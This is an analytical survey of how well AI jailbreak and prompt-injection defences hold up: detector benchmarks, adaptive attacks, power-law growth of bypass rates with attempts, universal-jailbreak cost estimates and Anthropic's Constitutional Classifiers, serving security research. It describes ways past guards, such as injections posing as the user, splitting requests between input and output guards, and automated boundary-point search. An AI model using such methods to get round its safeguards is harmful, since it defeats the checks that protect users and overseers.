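Changing an attack's style can greatly affect its success rate, even without a search. He and colleagues tested detectors on Gemini 2.5 Flash with four static templates, two of them well-known and crude and two posing as messages from the user. With Data Sentinel running, the crude templates succeeded about 1% of the time or less, and the others 26% to 28%. Without any defence, the rates were similar, at most 1.5% for the crude templates and about 33% for the others, so nearly all the apparent protection against the crude templates came from Gemini itself. A static test can therefore be easy or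 hard for a detector, depending on which templates the tester uses.

False positives are also a problem in practice. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent took the correct step on a web-browsing benchmark without any attacks. PIGuard lowered that rate from 99% to 8%. In the paper's AgentDojo tests, which used different settings from those of Nasr and colleagues, PIGuard reduced performance by only two percentage points. A detector's false-positive rate on one kind of text is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another.

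Giving a detector the user's task and the agent's next action can help. For example, "please send the file to the supplier" is suspicious if the user asked for a summary of the morning's email, but harmless if the user asked the agent to handle the supplier's requests.

### Newer detectors and their inventors' own attacks

Some detectors published in 2026 use this extra context, and their inventors tested them with adaptive attacks. The results are much better than those of the older detectors. But Data Sentinel had also done well in its inventors' adaptive tests, as had almost all of the thirteen image defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020. An attack can fail because the defence is strong or because the attack is weak, and inventors have less reason than outsiders to keep looking for a better attack.

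AgentWatcher uses the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly each word affected the output, to find the passages that most influenced an agent's action. A second language model then checks only those passages for an injection, using the user's task, the action and a list of written rules. For each action, AttriGuard, He and colleagues' defence, has a language model rewrite the outside text to remove its commands and persuasive framing, then has the agent choose again. If the agent no longer chooses the original action, AttriGuard blocks it.

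*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) detects jailbreaks by having a language model grade a user's request on two numerical scales, one for harm and one for safety. It combines the grades using the probabilities that the model assigns to each number.

| Detector | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks | What the figures measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfGrader | 2.5% | 8.3% on average, 20% for the best attack | Bypass rate, with Llama 3 8B |
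| AgentWatcher | 2% to 3% | 3% to 9% | Attack success rate on a code-completion dataset |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% and 9.8% | Attack success rate on agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B |

SelfGrader had the least convincing adaptive tests. Zhang and colleagues used three automated attacks that respond to feedback. The most successful one used Vicuna-13B, a language model from 2023, to write its attempts, and another used GPT-3.5, whereas Nasr and colleagues had used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far more capable model. SelfGrader had a false-positive rate of 1.9% in these tests, so it was not blocking everything. But its results against static attacks depended on the model that did the grading. With Vicuna-13B as the grader and a coarser scale, 55% of handwritten jailbreaks got through.

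Zhang and colleagues also attacked the guards directly by searching for a string that would make each one give its "allow" answer. SelfGrader blocked all of these attempts, but the search did not work well on other guards either. Adding the string lowered the share of handwritten jailbreaks that Llama Guard passed from 56% to 47%.

The search also had the wrong target for SelfGrader. Let $h$ be the harm grade and $s$ the safety grade, each from 0 to 100. SelfGrader's combined score is

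$$\frac{h + (100 - s)}{2}$$

and it flags requests that score above 50. The search tried to make the model answer 0. A harm grade of 0 means that the request is harmless, but a safety grade of 0 means that it is extremely dangerous. A string that pushed both grades to 0 would bring the combined score to exactly 50, the edge of the flagging range, whereas an attacker would want it near 0. An attack that aimed at the combined score would have been a much better test.

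Wang and colleagues tested AgentWatcher more directly by adapting two automated attack methods from 2023 to fool the main model and the detector at the same time. The attacks succeeded 55% and 60% of the time against the main model with no defence, but only 6% and 8% of the time with AgentWatcher.

They also wrote four attacks by hand, with added text meant to mislead the detector. These succeeded 3% to 9% of the time against AgentWatcher. With no defence, they succeeded only 21% to 28% of the time, compared with 32% and 50% for the ordinary static attacks on the same model. The added text seems to have made the injections less effective, so AgentWatcher accounts for only part of the low success rates against it.

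A bigger limitation is that all the adaptive tests used code completion. AgentWatcher's most impressive static result, at most 1% on AgentDojo, was not followed by adaptive tests with agents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that defending against strong adaptive attacks remains very difficult. They also give an example in which the extra context did not settle whether an email should be flagged. The user wanted the agent to buy a set of pencils, and AgentWatcher flagged a genuine email from someone else that asked for a light bulb and included login details for paying. The benchmark counts this as a false positive, though many people would have wanted the agent to stop and ask.

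AttriGuard had the strongest test of the three. The test extended Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search by giving the attacking model a description of the defence and a report on which actions it had blocked and why. In 61 AgentDojo scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, the search succeeded four times on Gemini and six times on Llama. Allowing 500 attempts on Gemini produced no further successes. The same attack on Gemini succeeded in 52% of scenarios against PIGuard and 82% against MELON.

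The adaptive test used a stricter AttriGuard setting than the static tests. The stricter setting probably reduces usefulness only slightly, because in a separate comparison the agent completed 68% of ordinary tasks with it and 71% with the standard setting. AttriGuard also made the agent about three times slower. With only 61 scenarios, four successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 16%.

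All the successful attacks aimed to get the agent to visit a particular website. Looking up a web page is a plausible step in many tasks, so the attacker could drop the commands and just mention that more information was available there. The agent still chose to visit the site after AttriGuard had rewritten the text. This is a narrower form of the look-alike problem, because the action has to resemble something the user might have wanted, even though the injection no longer has to resemble ordinary text. Sending money to a stranger rarely resembles such an action, so it is harder to trigger this way. He and colleagues also excluded scenarios that AttriGuard isn't designed to protect against, in which the user hands a decision over to outside text entirely, for example by telling the agent to complete whatever is on a to-do list that others can edit.

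Even this attack seems to have been weaker than it could have been. When He and colleagues ran it against MetaSecAlign, the model trained to resist injections, it succeeded in 25% of scenarios, compared with 96% for Nasr and colleagues' original search. The two groups used different scenarios, and the original search had up to 800 attempts, but its successful runs against MetaSecAlign typically needed only 37. AttriGuard's 6.6% and 9.8% are therefore best read as lower limits on what a capable attacker could achieve. Still, AttriGuard's lead over PIGuard and MELON under the same attack is too large to be due to chance, and it suggests that judging actions against the user's task works better than judging text by its wording.

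## How fast do bypass rates rise with attempts, time and money?

A guard that stops 99% of attempts can still fail against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 1%, this comes to 10% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100.

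The 63% figure assumes that every target, such as a forbidden request to a chatbot or an email planted for an agent, is equally weak. Suppose instead that each attempt has a 10% chance of success against one target in ten and no chance against the rest. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 1%, so a test that makes one attempt at each target can't distinguish the two cases. But after 100 attempts per target, the attacker has beaten nearly all of the weak targets and none of the others, so the success rate levels off at about 10%.

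### Why the last targets take so long

Real targets usually vary more smoothly than this. A common way to describe a probability that differs from one target to the next is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$ and whose mean is $a/(a+b)$. When $a$ is small, many targets have a $p$ very close to zero. The share of targets that survive $k$ attempts is the average of $(1-p)^k$ over the distribution:

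$$S(k)=\frac{\int_0^1 p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b+k-1}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}\,dp}=\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(b+k)}{\Gamma(a+b+k)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,k^{-a}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and the last step holds because $\Gamma(b+k)/\Gamma(a+b+k)$ approaches $k^{-a}$ as $k$ grows. The surviving share therefore follows a power law, so multiplying the number of attempts by ten divides the share by $10^a$, whatever the starting number. Most targets that survive $k$ attempts have $p$ below about $1/k$, and some of these always remain.

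The table gives the success rate in three imaginary cases with the same 1% average for a single attempt.

| Attempts | Every target at 1% | One target in ten at 10%, the rest at zero | Beta distribution with $a = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 43% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% | 78% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10% | 93% |

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved that a power law appears when the density of per-attempt success rates $p$ behaves like $p^{a-1}$ near zero, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. They checked this on records of repeated jailbreak attempts with 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over all requests, that chance followed a power law for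 Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini models. Llama 3 8B was the exception because every request worked on it within the budget, leaving no very hard requests to slow the average decline.

This result also lets developers forecast the rest of the curve from an estimate of how $p$ varies across targets, instead of making a huge number of attempts. On synthetic data, Schaeffer and colleagues matched the accuracy of the usual method with 100 to 10,000 times less computation. The forecast is least reliable for the targets that are hardest to bypass, because a tester who makes 1,000 attempts at each one cannot measure a $p$ below one in a thousand and has to assume a shape for that part of the distribution.

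The formula also shows how much a guard slows an attacker. Suppose a guard misses one in ten of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, and misses them at random. Then $p$ is ten times lower for every target, and the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to do equally well. If the misses follow a pattern, an attacker who finds it can succeed with far fewer attempts.

### Attackers who learn

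Attempts are rarely independent in practice. Some guards always give the same text the same score, so repeating a failed attempt word for word is useless, and a provider may ban the account before the attacker gets very far. Both make the bypass rate rise more slowly than the formula predicts, while learning from earlier attempts makes it rise faster.

Jain and colleagues measured the effect of repeated attempts in 945 contests, each between two language models. The attacking model had up to 15 rounds to make the defending model break a rule, such as by revealing a password or approving a conference paper that should have been rejected. Only the attacker remembered earlier rounds. Three models took both roles. The table shows how often each one had failed as defender by a given round.

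| Round | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

The bypass rate was still rising when the contests ended. If attempts were independent and each had a 0.3% chance of success, the rate would have been below 5% by round 15, and lower still if some targets were harder to bypass than others. But the first round had only three successes, so the starting rate is too uncertain to conclude much from this comparison.

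A separate experiment on three of the scenarios gives better evidence. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while an attacker that couldn't see them won none of 36. Both had 15 attempts.

Memory helps the defender too. In another experiment on three scenarios, the attacker won 57% of contests against defenders that started afresh and 31% against defenders that remembered the conversation. When Jain and colleagues also told the attacker that it was in one continuing conversation, it won 15%. An attacker who can open a new session for each attempt therefore has an advantage.

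The 11.4% is an average over scenarios that ranged from easy to apparently impossible. Six of the 21 never produced a success. The models also had different weaknesses. In a larger follow-up, Opus 4.6 revealed a previous user's password in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini in 3 of 60. When the attacker forged reviewers' scores, Gemini accepted the paper in 26 of 60 contests and Opus in none.

These figures are for the models alone, without a separate guard, and the models only wrote out decisions without carrying them out. A guard would probably have lowered the rates, but the benchmark doesn't measure by how much.

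### Success rates in system cards

Very few system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of new models, show how attackers' success rate rises with repeated attempts. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared four developers in June 2026 and found that only Anthropic showed this. OpenAI gave a single score for prompt injection, and Google and Meta showed no results over repeated attempts. The following curves therefore all describe Anthropic's models.

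| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6 operating a computer, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6 operating a computer, with safeguards | – | 57.1% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6 writing code, no added safeguards | – | 0% after 200 |
| Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
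| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the Opus 4.5 figures, along with attack success rates as high as 92% for competing models. If every target had been equally weak, a 4.7% success rate per attempt would have become 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The real curve flattened much sooner, with the share of unbroken targets falling from 66% after 10 attempts to 37% after 100, which corresponds to a power-law exponent of about 0.25. At that pace, about a fifth of the targets would remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts. Assuming equally weak targets therefore badly overstates what a persistent attacker achieves here, but the 4.7% single-attempt rate understates it even more.

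The results for Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat took from the model's February 2026 system card, are the only ones in the table that separate the model from the safeguards around it. After 200 attempts, the safeguards had prevented about a quarter of the attacker's otherwise successful attacks. That benefit is modest, and the type of task mattered far more. The attacker usually succeeded when the model controlled a computer through its screen, but never when it worked in a restricted coding environment.

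Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, built the older benchmark with AISI. The two had run a public contest in which people tried to make AI agents break their rules, and AISI has used attacks from it to compare models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe another large public competition, on prompt injection, in a study that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes.

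According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news service, the older benchmark was replaced because Claude models had almost reached the best possible score on it. The newer one covers 28 scenarios with 1,130 attack patterns. The drop from 63% for Opus 4.5 to 2.0% for Opus 5 therefore reflects both a better model and a different test. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which were tested on the same benchmark, the success rate after 15 attempts fell by nearly two thirds. But a ready-made set of attack patterns may understate what an attacker could achieve by searching for attacks against Opus 5 itself.

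The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. When $n$ independent trials all fail, the true rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, which here means 2.3%. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, discussed a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts had failed. By the same rule, attempts like those succeed less than 0.05% of the time. An attacker with a true rate of 0.05% would still have a 63% chance of at least one success in 2,000 attempts. Willison raised a different objection, that 6,000 failures are no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach, and he advised against using agents where one injection could do irreversible damage.

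### What a universal jailbreak costs

An attacker who wants help with a weapon would rather have one technique that works on every question than start again each time. In July 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, estimated the cost of finding one. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as universal if it gets useful answers to at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in any one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

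The attacks came from 67 building blocks, most adapted from public sources, which can be combined into more than 100 million jailbreaks. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester chose another 500. Testing began with 8 requests per domain, then moved to 24 others, and finally to all 72. A combination had to work on at least half of the requests in each of the first two rounds to advance. Three automated graders judged the answers. Compared with human labels, they missed 24% of real successes and counted 2% of failures as successes, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher than reported.

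| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. Someone equally experienced could expect to succeed on the first or second try.

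The $58 and $278 are simple averages: the money spent on the attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated what a careful attacker who needs only one would spend:

$$\text{cost}=c\times\bigl[8+s\,(103-8)\bigr]\times\frac{N}{W}\times R$$

The attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half of them. The attacker then runs a full check on the share $s$ that passes, using 103 requests, which is enough to be statistically confident that a candidate is universal. An attempt costs $c$ on average. About $W$ of $N$ candidates would pass both stages, so the attacker has to try about $N/W$ candidates to find one that passes. $R$ raises the estimate when the successful candidates are variations on one idea.

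Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents, one in 10 candidates passes the first stage, one in 50 passes both, and none are near-duplicates. The attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts per candidate, so testing 50 candidates costs $17.50. Running the full check on all 50 would cost $103.

For Grok 4.5, this method gives costs ranging from $102 for the chemical domain to $206 for cyber. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts cyber at $24 and calls it Grok's weakest domain, apparently using the simple average. The easiest domain to break therefore depends on the method, but both methods rank the models in the same order. The announcement also wrongly states that $58 bought an attack that worked in every domain. A jailbreak counted if it worked in just one domain, and the random search found no jailbreak that worked for biology on any of the four models.

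The $14,000 is a lower limit on the cost. When a search finds nothing, $W$ is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues therefore set $W$ to 3, because if the true value were higher, the search would have found at least one jailbreak with 95% probability. The limit depends more on the size of the test than on the model. The same figure, more precisely $14,200, appears wherever the random search failed, including for Grok 4.5 on biology. We therefore cannot tell from it whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger, or by how much either one exceeds the limit.

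The attacks went through each company's API, so they had to beat both the model's own training and any guards around it. FAR.AI also sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak, and the results give some clues about which of these stopped the attacks. The systems blocked at least 80% of the biology requests before the model began to answer, and biology was the domain where random search failed against all four. Fable 5's system blocked every plain request in every domain. GPT-5.6 Sol's system blocked at most 20% of the plain requests about chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, yet no universal jailbreak worked there either, so guards that act before the model answers cannot fully explain that system's resistance.

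The test's most important limit is that every attack was static. Timm and colleagues left out methods that search against the live target, including GCG and AISI's own automated attack, because running them across so many combinations and requests would have been too expensive. They acknowledge that these methods can work especially well on the most robust models, where static attacks stop improving. The $14,000 figure therefore doesn't estimate what an adaptive attacker would pay to break Fable 5. The costs also exclude the attacker's labour and assume access to FAR.AI's software. The graders checked whether the answers were specific, relevant and apparently usable, but not whether they were correct.

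### Hours of expert work

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how much expert working time it took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. It took 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than 7 hours for the later one, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

This is real progress, and AISI attributes it to extra layers of protection such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. But the two times measure different kinds of work, because the expert used an already public weakness on the first system and needed a new attack for the second. If someone published the seven-hour attack, others might be able to repeat it in minutes until the company fixed the problem. The comparison also covers only two systems, both unnamed. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's work on jailbreaks, calls expert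 time a "pretty rough metric".

The times varied just as much between domains and companies. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies said that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Some of the latest models from different companies took about 30 minutes, and others about 5 hours. Companies use their best guards on a few narrow subjects, so a system can resist attacks on biology questions for hours but fail quickly on other subjects. Models with published parameters are the easiest to break because a user can remove the guard.

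At the time of the report, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. FAR.AI found none in four models from Anthropic and OpenAI (the two in the table and their predecessors), but the results are compatible. AISI's experts could invent new attacks and adapt them to each system, while FAR.AI drew combinations from a fixed list. The two groups also tested different models, and by 2026 the strongest ones may have taken far more than 7 hours to jailbreak.

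### Which side is gaining?

UK AISI found little sign that models become harder to attack simply by becoming more capable. In data from its contest with Gray Swan, differences in general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The effort a company had put into its defences seemed to matter much more.

The picture changes when the attacker is another AI model. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They first removed the attackers' own tendency to refuse, then gave them up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, using four published methods. They scored both models on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for language models. If $A$ is the attacker's score, $T$ is the target's, and $\operatorname{logit}(x)=\log\frac{x}{1-x}$, then the typical relationship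 was

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{success rate})=1.73\,\bigl[\operatorname{logit}(A)-\operatorname{logit}(T)\bigr]-0.79$$

The formula predicts a success rate of 31% when the attacker and target have equal scores. The predicted rate is 8% if the attacker scores 60% and the target scores 80%, and 71% if those scores are reversed.

The two findings can be reconciled. The contest's attackers were people, and if they were more skilled than all of the models at this kind of persuasion, differences among the models would have mattered little. Panfilov and colleagues also used a much wider range of models, including some very weak ones. Four early Llama models in their study were far more robust than their exam scores predicted, probably because of unusually heavy safety training. This fits AISI's view that effort matters.

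The formula implies that an attacker whose ability stays fixed, such as a person working alone, does worse against each new generation of targets. It also implies that a model already in use becomes more vulnerable as attackers improve. UK AISI put the gap between closed models and freely downloadable ones at four to eight months. By that estimate, a company that keeps the same model in service for a year will face attacks from downloadable models at least as capable as its own.

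This forecast uses exam scores to measure skill at attacking, and Panfilov and colleagues warned that specialised training could make those scores a poor guide. That has since happened. Yin and colleagues trained a small attacking model that beat much stronger targets, so a large gap in general capability no longer offers much protection by itself.

Panfilov and colleagues tested models without separate guards, and guards may be more vulnerable. A guard has to check every message at low cost, so it is often much smaller than the model it protects. AISI points out that a more capable system can be easier to attack if it understands messages that a weaker monitoring model cannot.

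Falling prices also let attackers make more attempts. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. If bypass rates followed Opus 4.5's curve, 13 times as many attempts would roughly halve the share of targets not yet bypassed. The attacker would not get the full benefit, because cheaper models reduce only the cost of writing attacks. The target's developer sets the price of each query and can limit how many one customer makes. Lower prices also help the developer, who can afford to run a larger guard on every message or to run the attacker's search before release.

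## Do the strongest deployed classifiers hold?

Most of the tests so far were of small classifiers that anyone can download or buy. Anthropic and OpenAI run much stronger ones for a few subjects, above all biological weapons. Anthropic has published two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers along with the results of attacks on them, so we can follow one defence as both attackers and defenders improved. People working by hand have rarely beaten these guards. An automated search by UK AISI beat them for a few hundred dollars, although AISI had advantages that an ordinary attacker lacks.

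### Training a guard from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds a guard from a "constitution", a list of written rules about which content to allow and which to block. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless replies to them. Software produces more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The model also writes new attacks based on descriptions of old ones. The guard also trains on harmless text collected from contractors, so that it learns what to allow. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new training data.

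The first generation had two guards. One read the user's request. The other read the reply as the chatbot wrote it and estimated, after each word fragment, whether the complete reply would be harmful. If $p_t$ is the estimate after fragment $t$ and $\tau$ is the threshold, the whole reply reaches the user only if

$$\max_t \, p_t \leq \tau$$

A single high estimate anywhere in the reply stops it. This makes it harder to hide a harmful passage in a long harmless answer, but every extra fragment is another chance for a false positive. Sharma and colleagues first trained the guard on the individual estimates and gradually shifted to the running maximum, because training on the maximum from the start could be unstable.

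### The first human trials

Anthropic tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find faults. Participants had to find one technique that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an answer from a model without safeguards. The 183 active participants spent roughly 4,700 hours in total (plausible range 3,200 to 7,400) and could earn up to $15,000.

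None of the 113 reports met the standard on all ten questions, and nine met it on more than six. One report appeared to succeed completely because a software error let up to 128 word fragments through after the guard had flagged the reply. Many of the better reports exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected details.

This record comes from a prototype that no company could have offered to customers, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with smaller guard models and many more rules about permitted content. It increased the computing needed to run the chatbot by 23.7% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which is too few to rule out chance. In an automated test, 86% of jailbreaks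 worked without the guards and 4.4% worked with them.

Those attacks were static. The practical version covered only chemical weapons, and when Sharma and colleagues applied the same methods to the prototype's broader rules, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to jailbreak a Claude model guarded by classifiers, using eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

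The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from a grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the guards unchanged all week, although it could normally respond to a successful attack. The demonstration was harder in another way, because participants had only seven days and real attackers have no such limit.

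Anthropic measures its guards by universal jailbreaks because of how it expects a weapons project to go wrong. A novice needs correct, detailed help with many steps in a row and can't tell good advice from bad. The most successful bounty participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If a project had ten steps, and each had an independent 60% chance of getting such an answer, the chance of getting all ten would be

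$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.6\%$$

Sharma and colleagues present a calculation of this kind as an illustration. Its assumptions favour the defender, because an attacker who fails at one step can reword the question and try again, and a partial answer may be enough for some steps.

### Judging the reply in its conversation

In further testing, Anthropic found ways past the first generation, most of which exploited the separation between the two guards. An attacker could scatter a request through a longer harmless text, or have the chatbot disguise its answer so that it looked innocent when read without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes the redesign that followed.

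The first change replaced both guards with one "exchange classifier" that reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. In bounty tests, attackers found less than half as many serious vulnerabilities per query as they had with separate guards. But the exchange classifier took 50% more compute, because a larger model had to read every reply.

The second change cut that cost by splitting the work. A cheap guard screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. If the cheap guard costs $c_1$ per exchange, the expensive one costs $c_2$, and a share $e$ of exchanges goes on to the second, the average cost is

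$$c_1 + e\,c_2$$

In Anthropic's two-stage system, the first guard used about a third as much compute as the second ($c_1 \approx c_2/3$) and escalated about 10% of traffic to it ($e \approx 0.1$). Average compute was therefore 43% of what running the second guard on everything would take. The first guard can have many false positives, because each one adds only a little computing time and doesn't refuse a customer. It must have few misses, because the second guard never checks what the first one lets through.

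By this arithmetic, the first guard accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost. The third change replaced it with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the chatbot's activations, the numbers its network computes while processing text. If $a_t$ is the list of activations at fragment $t$, the probe's estimate is

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot a_t + b)$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The chatbot has already computed the activations, so the probe adds little more than one multiplication for each of them. Cunningham and colleagues give an example based on open models, in which a probe needs about 377,000 operations per fragment and a separate guard with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 20,000 times as many.

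Averaging the probe's scores over neighbouring fragments prevents one odd word from stopping a reply, as could happen when the decision relied on the maximum score. If the average is high enough, a separate exchange classifier also reads the conversation, and the final decision weights the two scores nearly equally. The combination worked better than either part alone on about 7,000 recorded jailbreaks. The probe's scores also matched the classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other, so the probe probably detected signs of harm that the classifier missed.

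Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its final output. The recorded jailbreaks cannot test this claim because nobody designed them to fool a probe.

### What 1,700 hours of testing established

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, starting with their own implementation of the separate guards. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

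| System | Computing cost, relative to separate guards | Ordinary traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Two-stage system with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The last row describes the finished system. Its widely quoted 40-fold saving in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Compared with the separate guards, the saving is about 29-fold. The finished system uses about 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

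The improvement in refusals is less impressive than Anthropic's announcement suggests. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the older figure came from a different system and a much smaller sample. The separate guards in the table refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the finished one. Still, a commercial service can tolerate a refusal rate of 0.05%, unlike the prototype's 44%.

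Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the finished system. No attack got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One attack, which took 30 hours to find, got answers to six or seven of the questions.

Whether that attack was universal depends on the definition. Sharma and colleagues' definition requires success on "the vast majority" of questions, and FAR.AI's threshold is 75%, or six out of eight. FAR.AI used different questions and graders, so the attack might not have passed its test. But if an attack can miss the standard by one or two questions, "no universal jailbreak" is a weaker claim than it sounds.

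The distinction between universal and narrow jailbreaks mattered again in June 2026, when a jailbreak of Claude Mythos led the US government to intervene. Willison noted that Anthropic described the jailbreak as potentially "narrow, non-universal" and still maintained that nobody had found a universal one.

The table also gives only weak evidence that the finished system is harder to break than the separate guards. At the old rate of 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, 198,000 queries would yield 3.7 on average. If these finds follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, the chance of finding one or none would be

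$$e^{-3.7}(1+3.7) \approx 12\%$$

So a system no better than its predecessor would have produced a result this good about one time in eight. Anthropic also changed the test by raising the rewards for universal attacks, replacing half the questions and showing participants examples of the grading. Some of these changes probably helped the attackers, and if so, the improvement is larger than the table shows.

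### AISI's automated attack

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), published by UK AISI in February 2026, describes an automated attack that found a way past the guards on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The only feedback the program received was whether the system had flagged each input. Random search with the same feedback failed even against a basic guard that AISI built for comparison, so the number of attempts alone does not explain the attack's success.

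OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 also works in two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The first stage checks whether a message is about biology, and messages that are go to a second classifier that uses more compute. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of harm instead.

| | Anthropic's classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the system tested | 27 November 2025 | 6–7 November 2025 |
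| Queries used in the search | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of the queries | $330 | $210 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 tries per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Average score with simple follow-up prompting | 68% | not reported |
| Best score with follow-up prompting | 80.4% | not reported |

The scores measure how many of the technical details on a checklist the answers contained. All the questions concerned biological misuse, and none had been used in the search for the attack, so the attack was reusable. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bounty programme's standard for a universal jailbreak. It was also the first fully automated attack Anthropic knew of that had beaten its classifiers without inside information.

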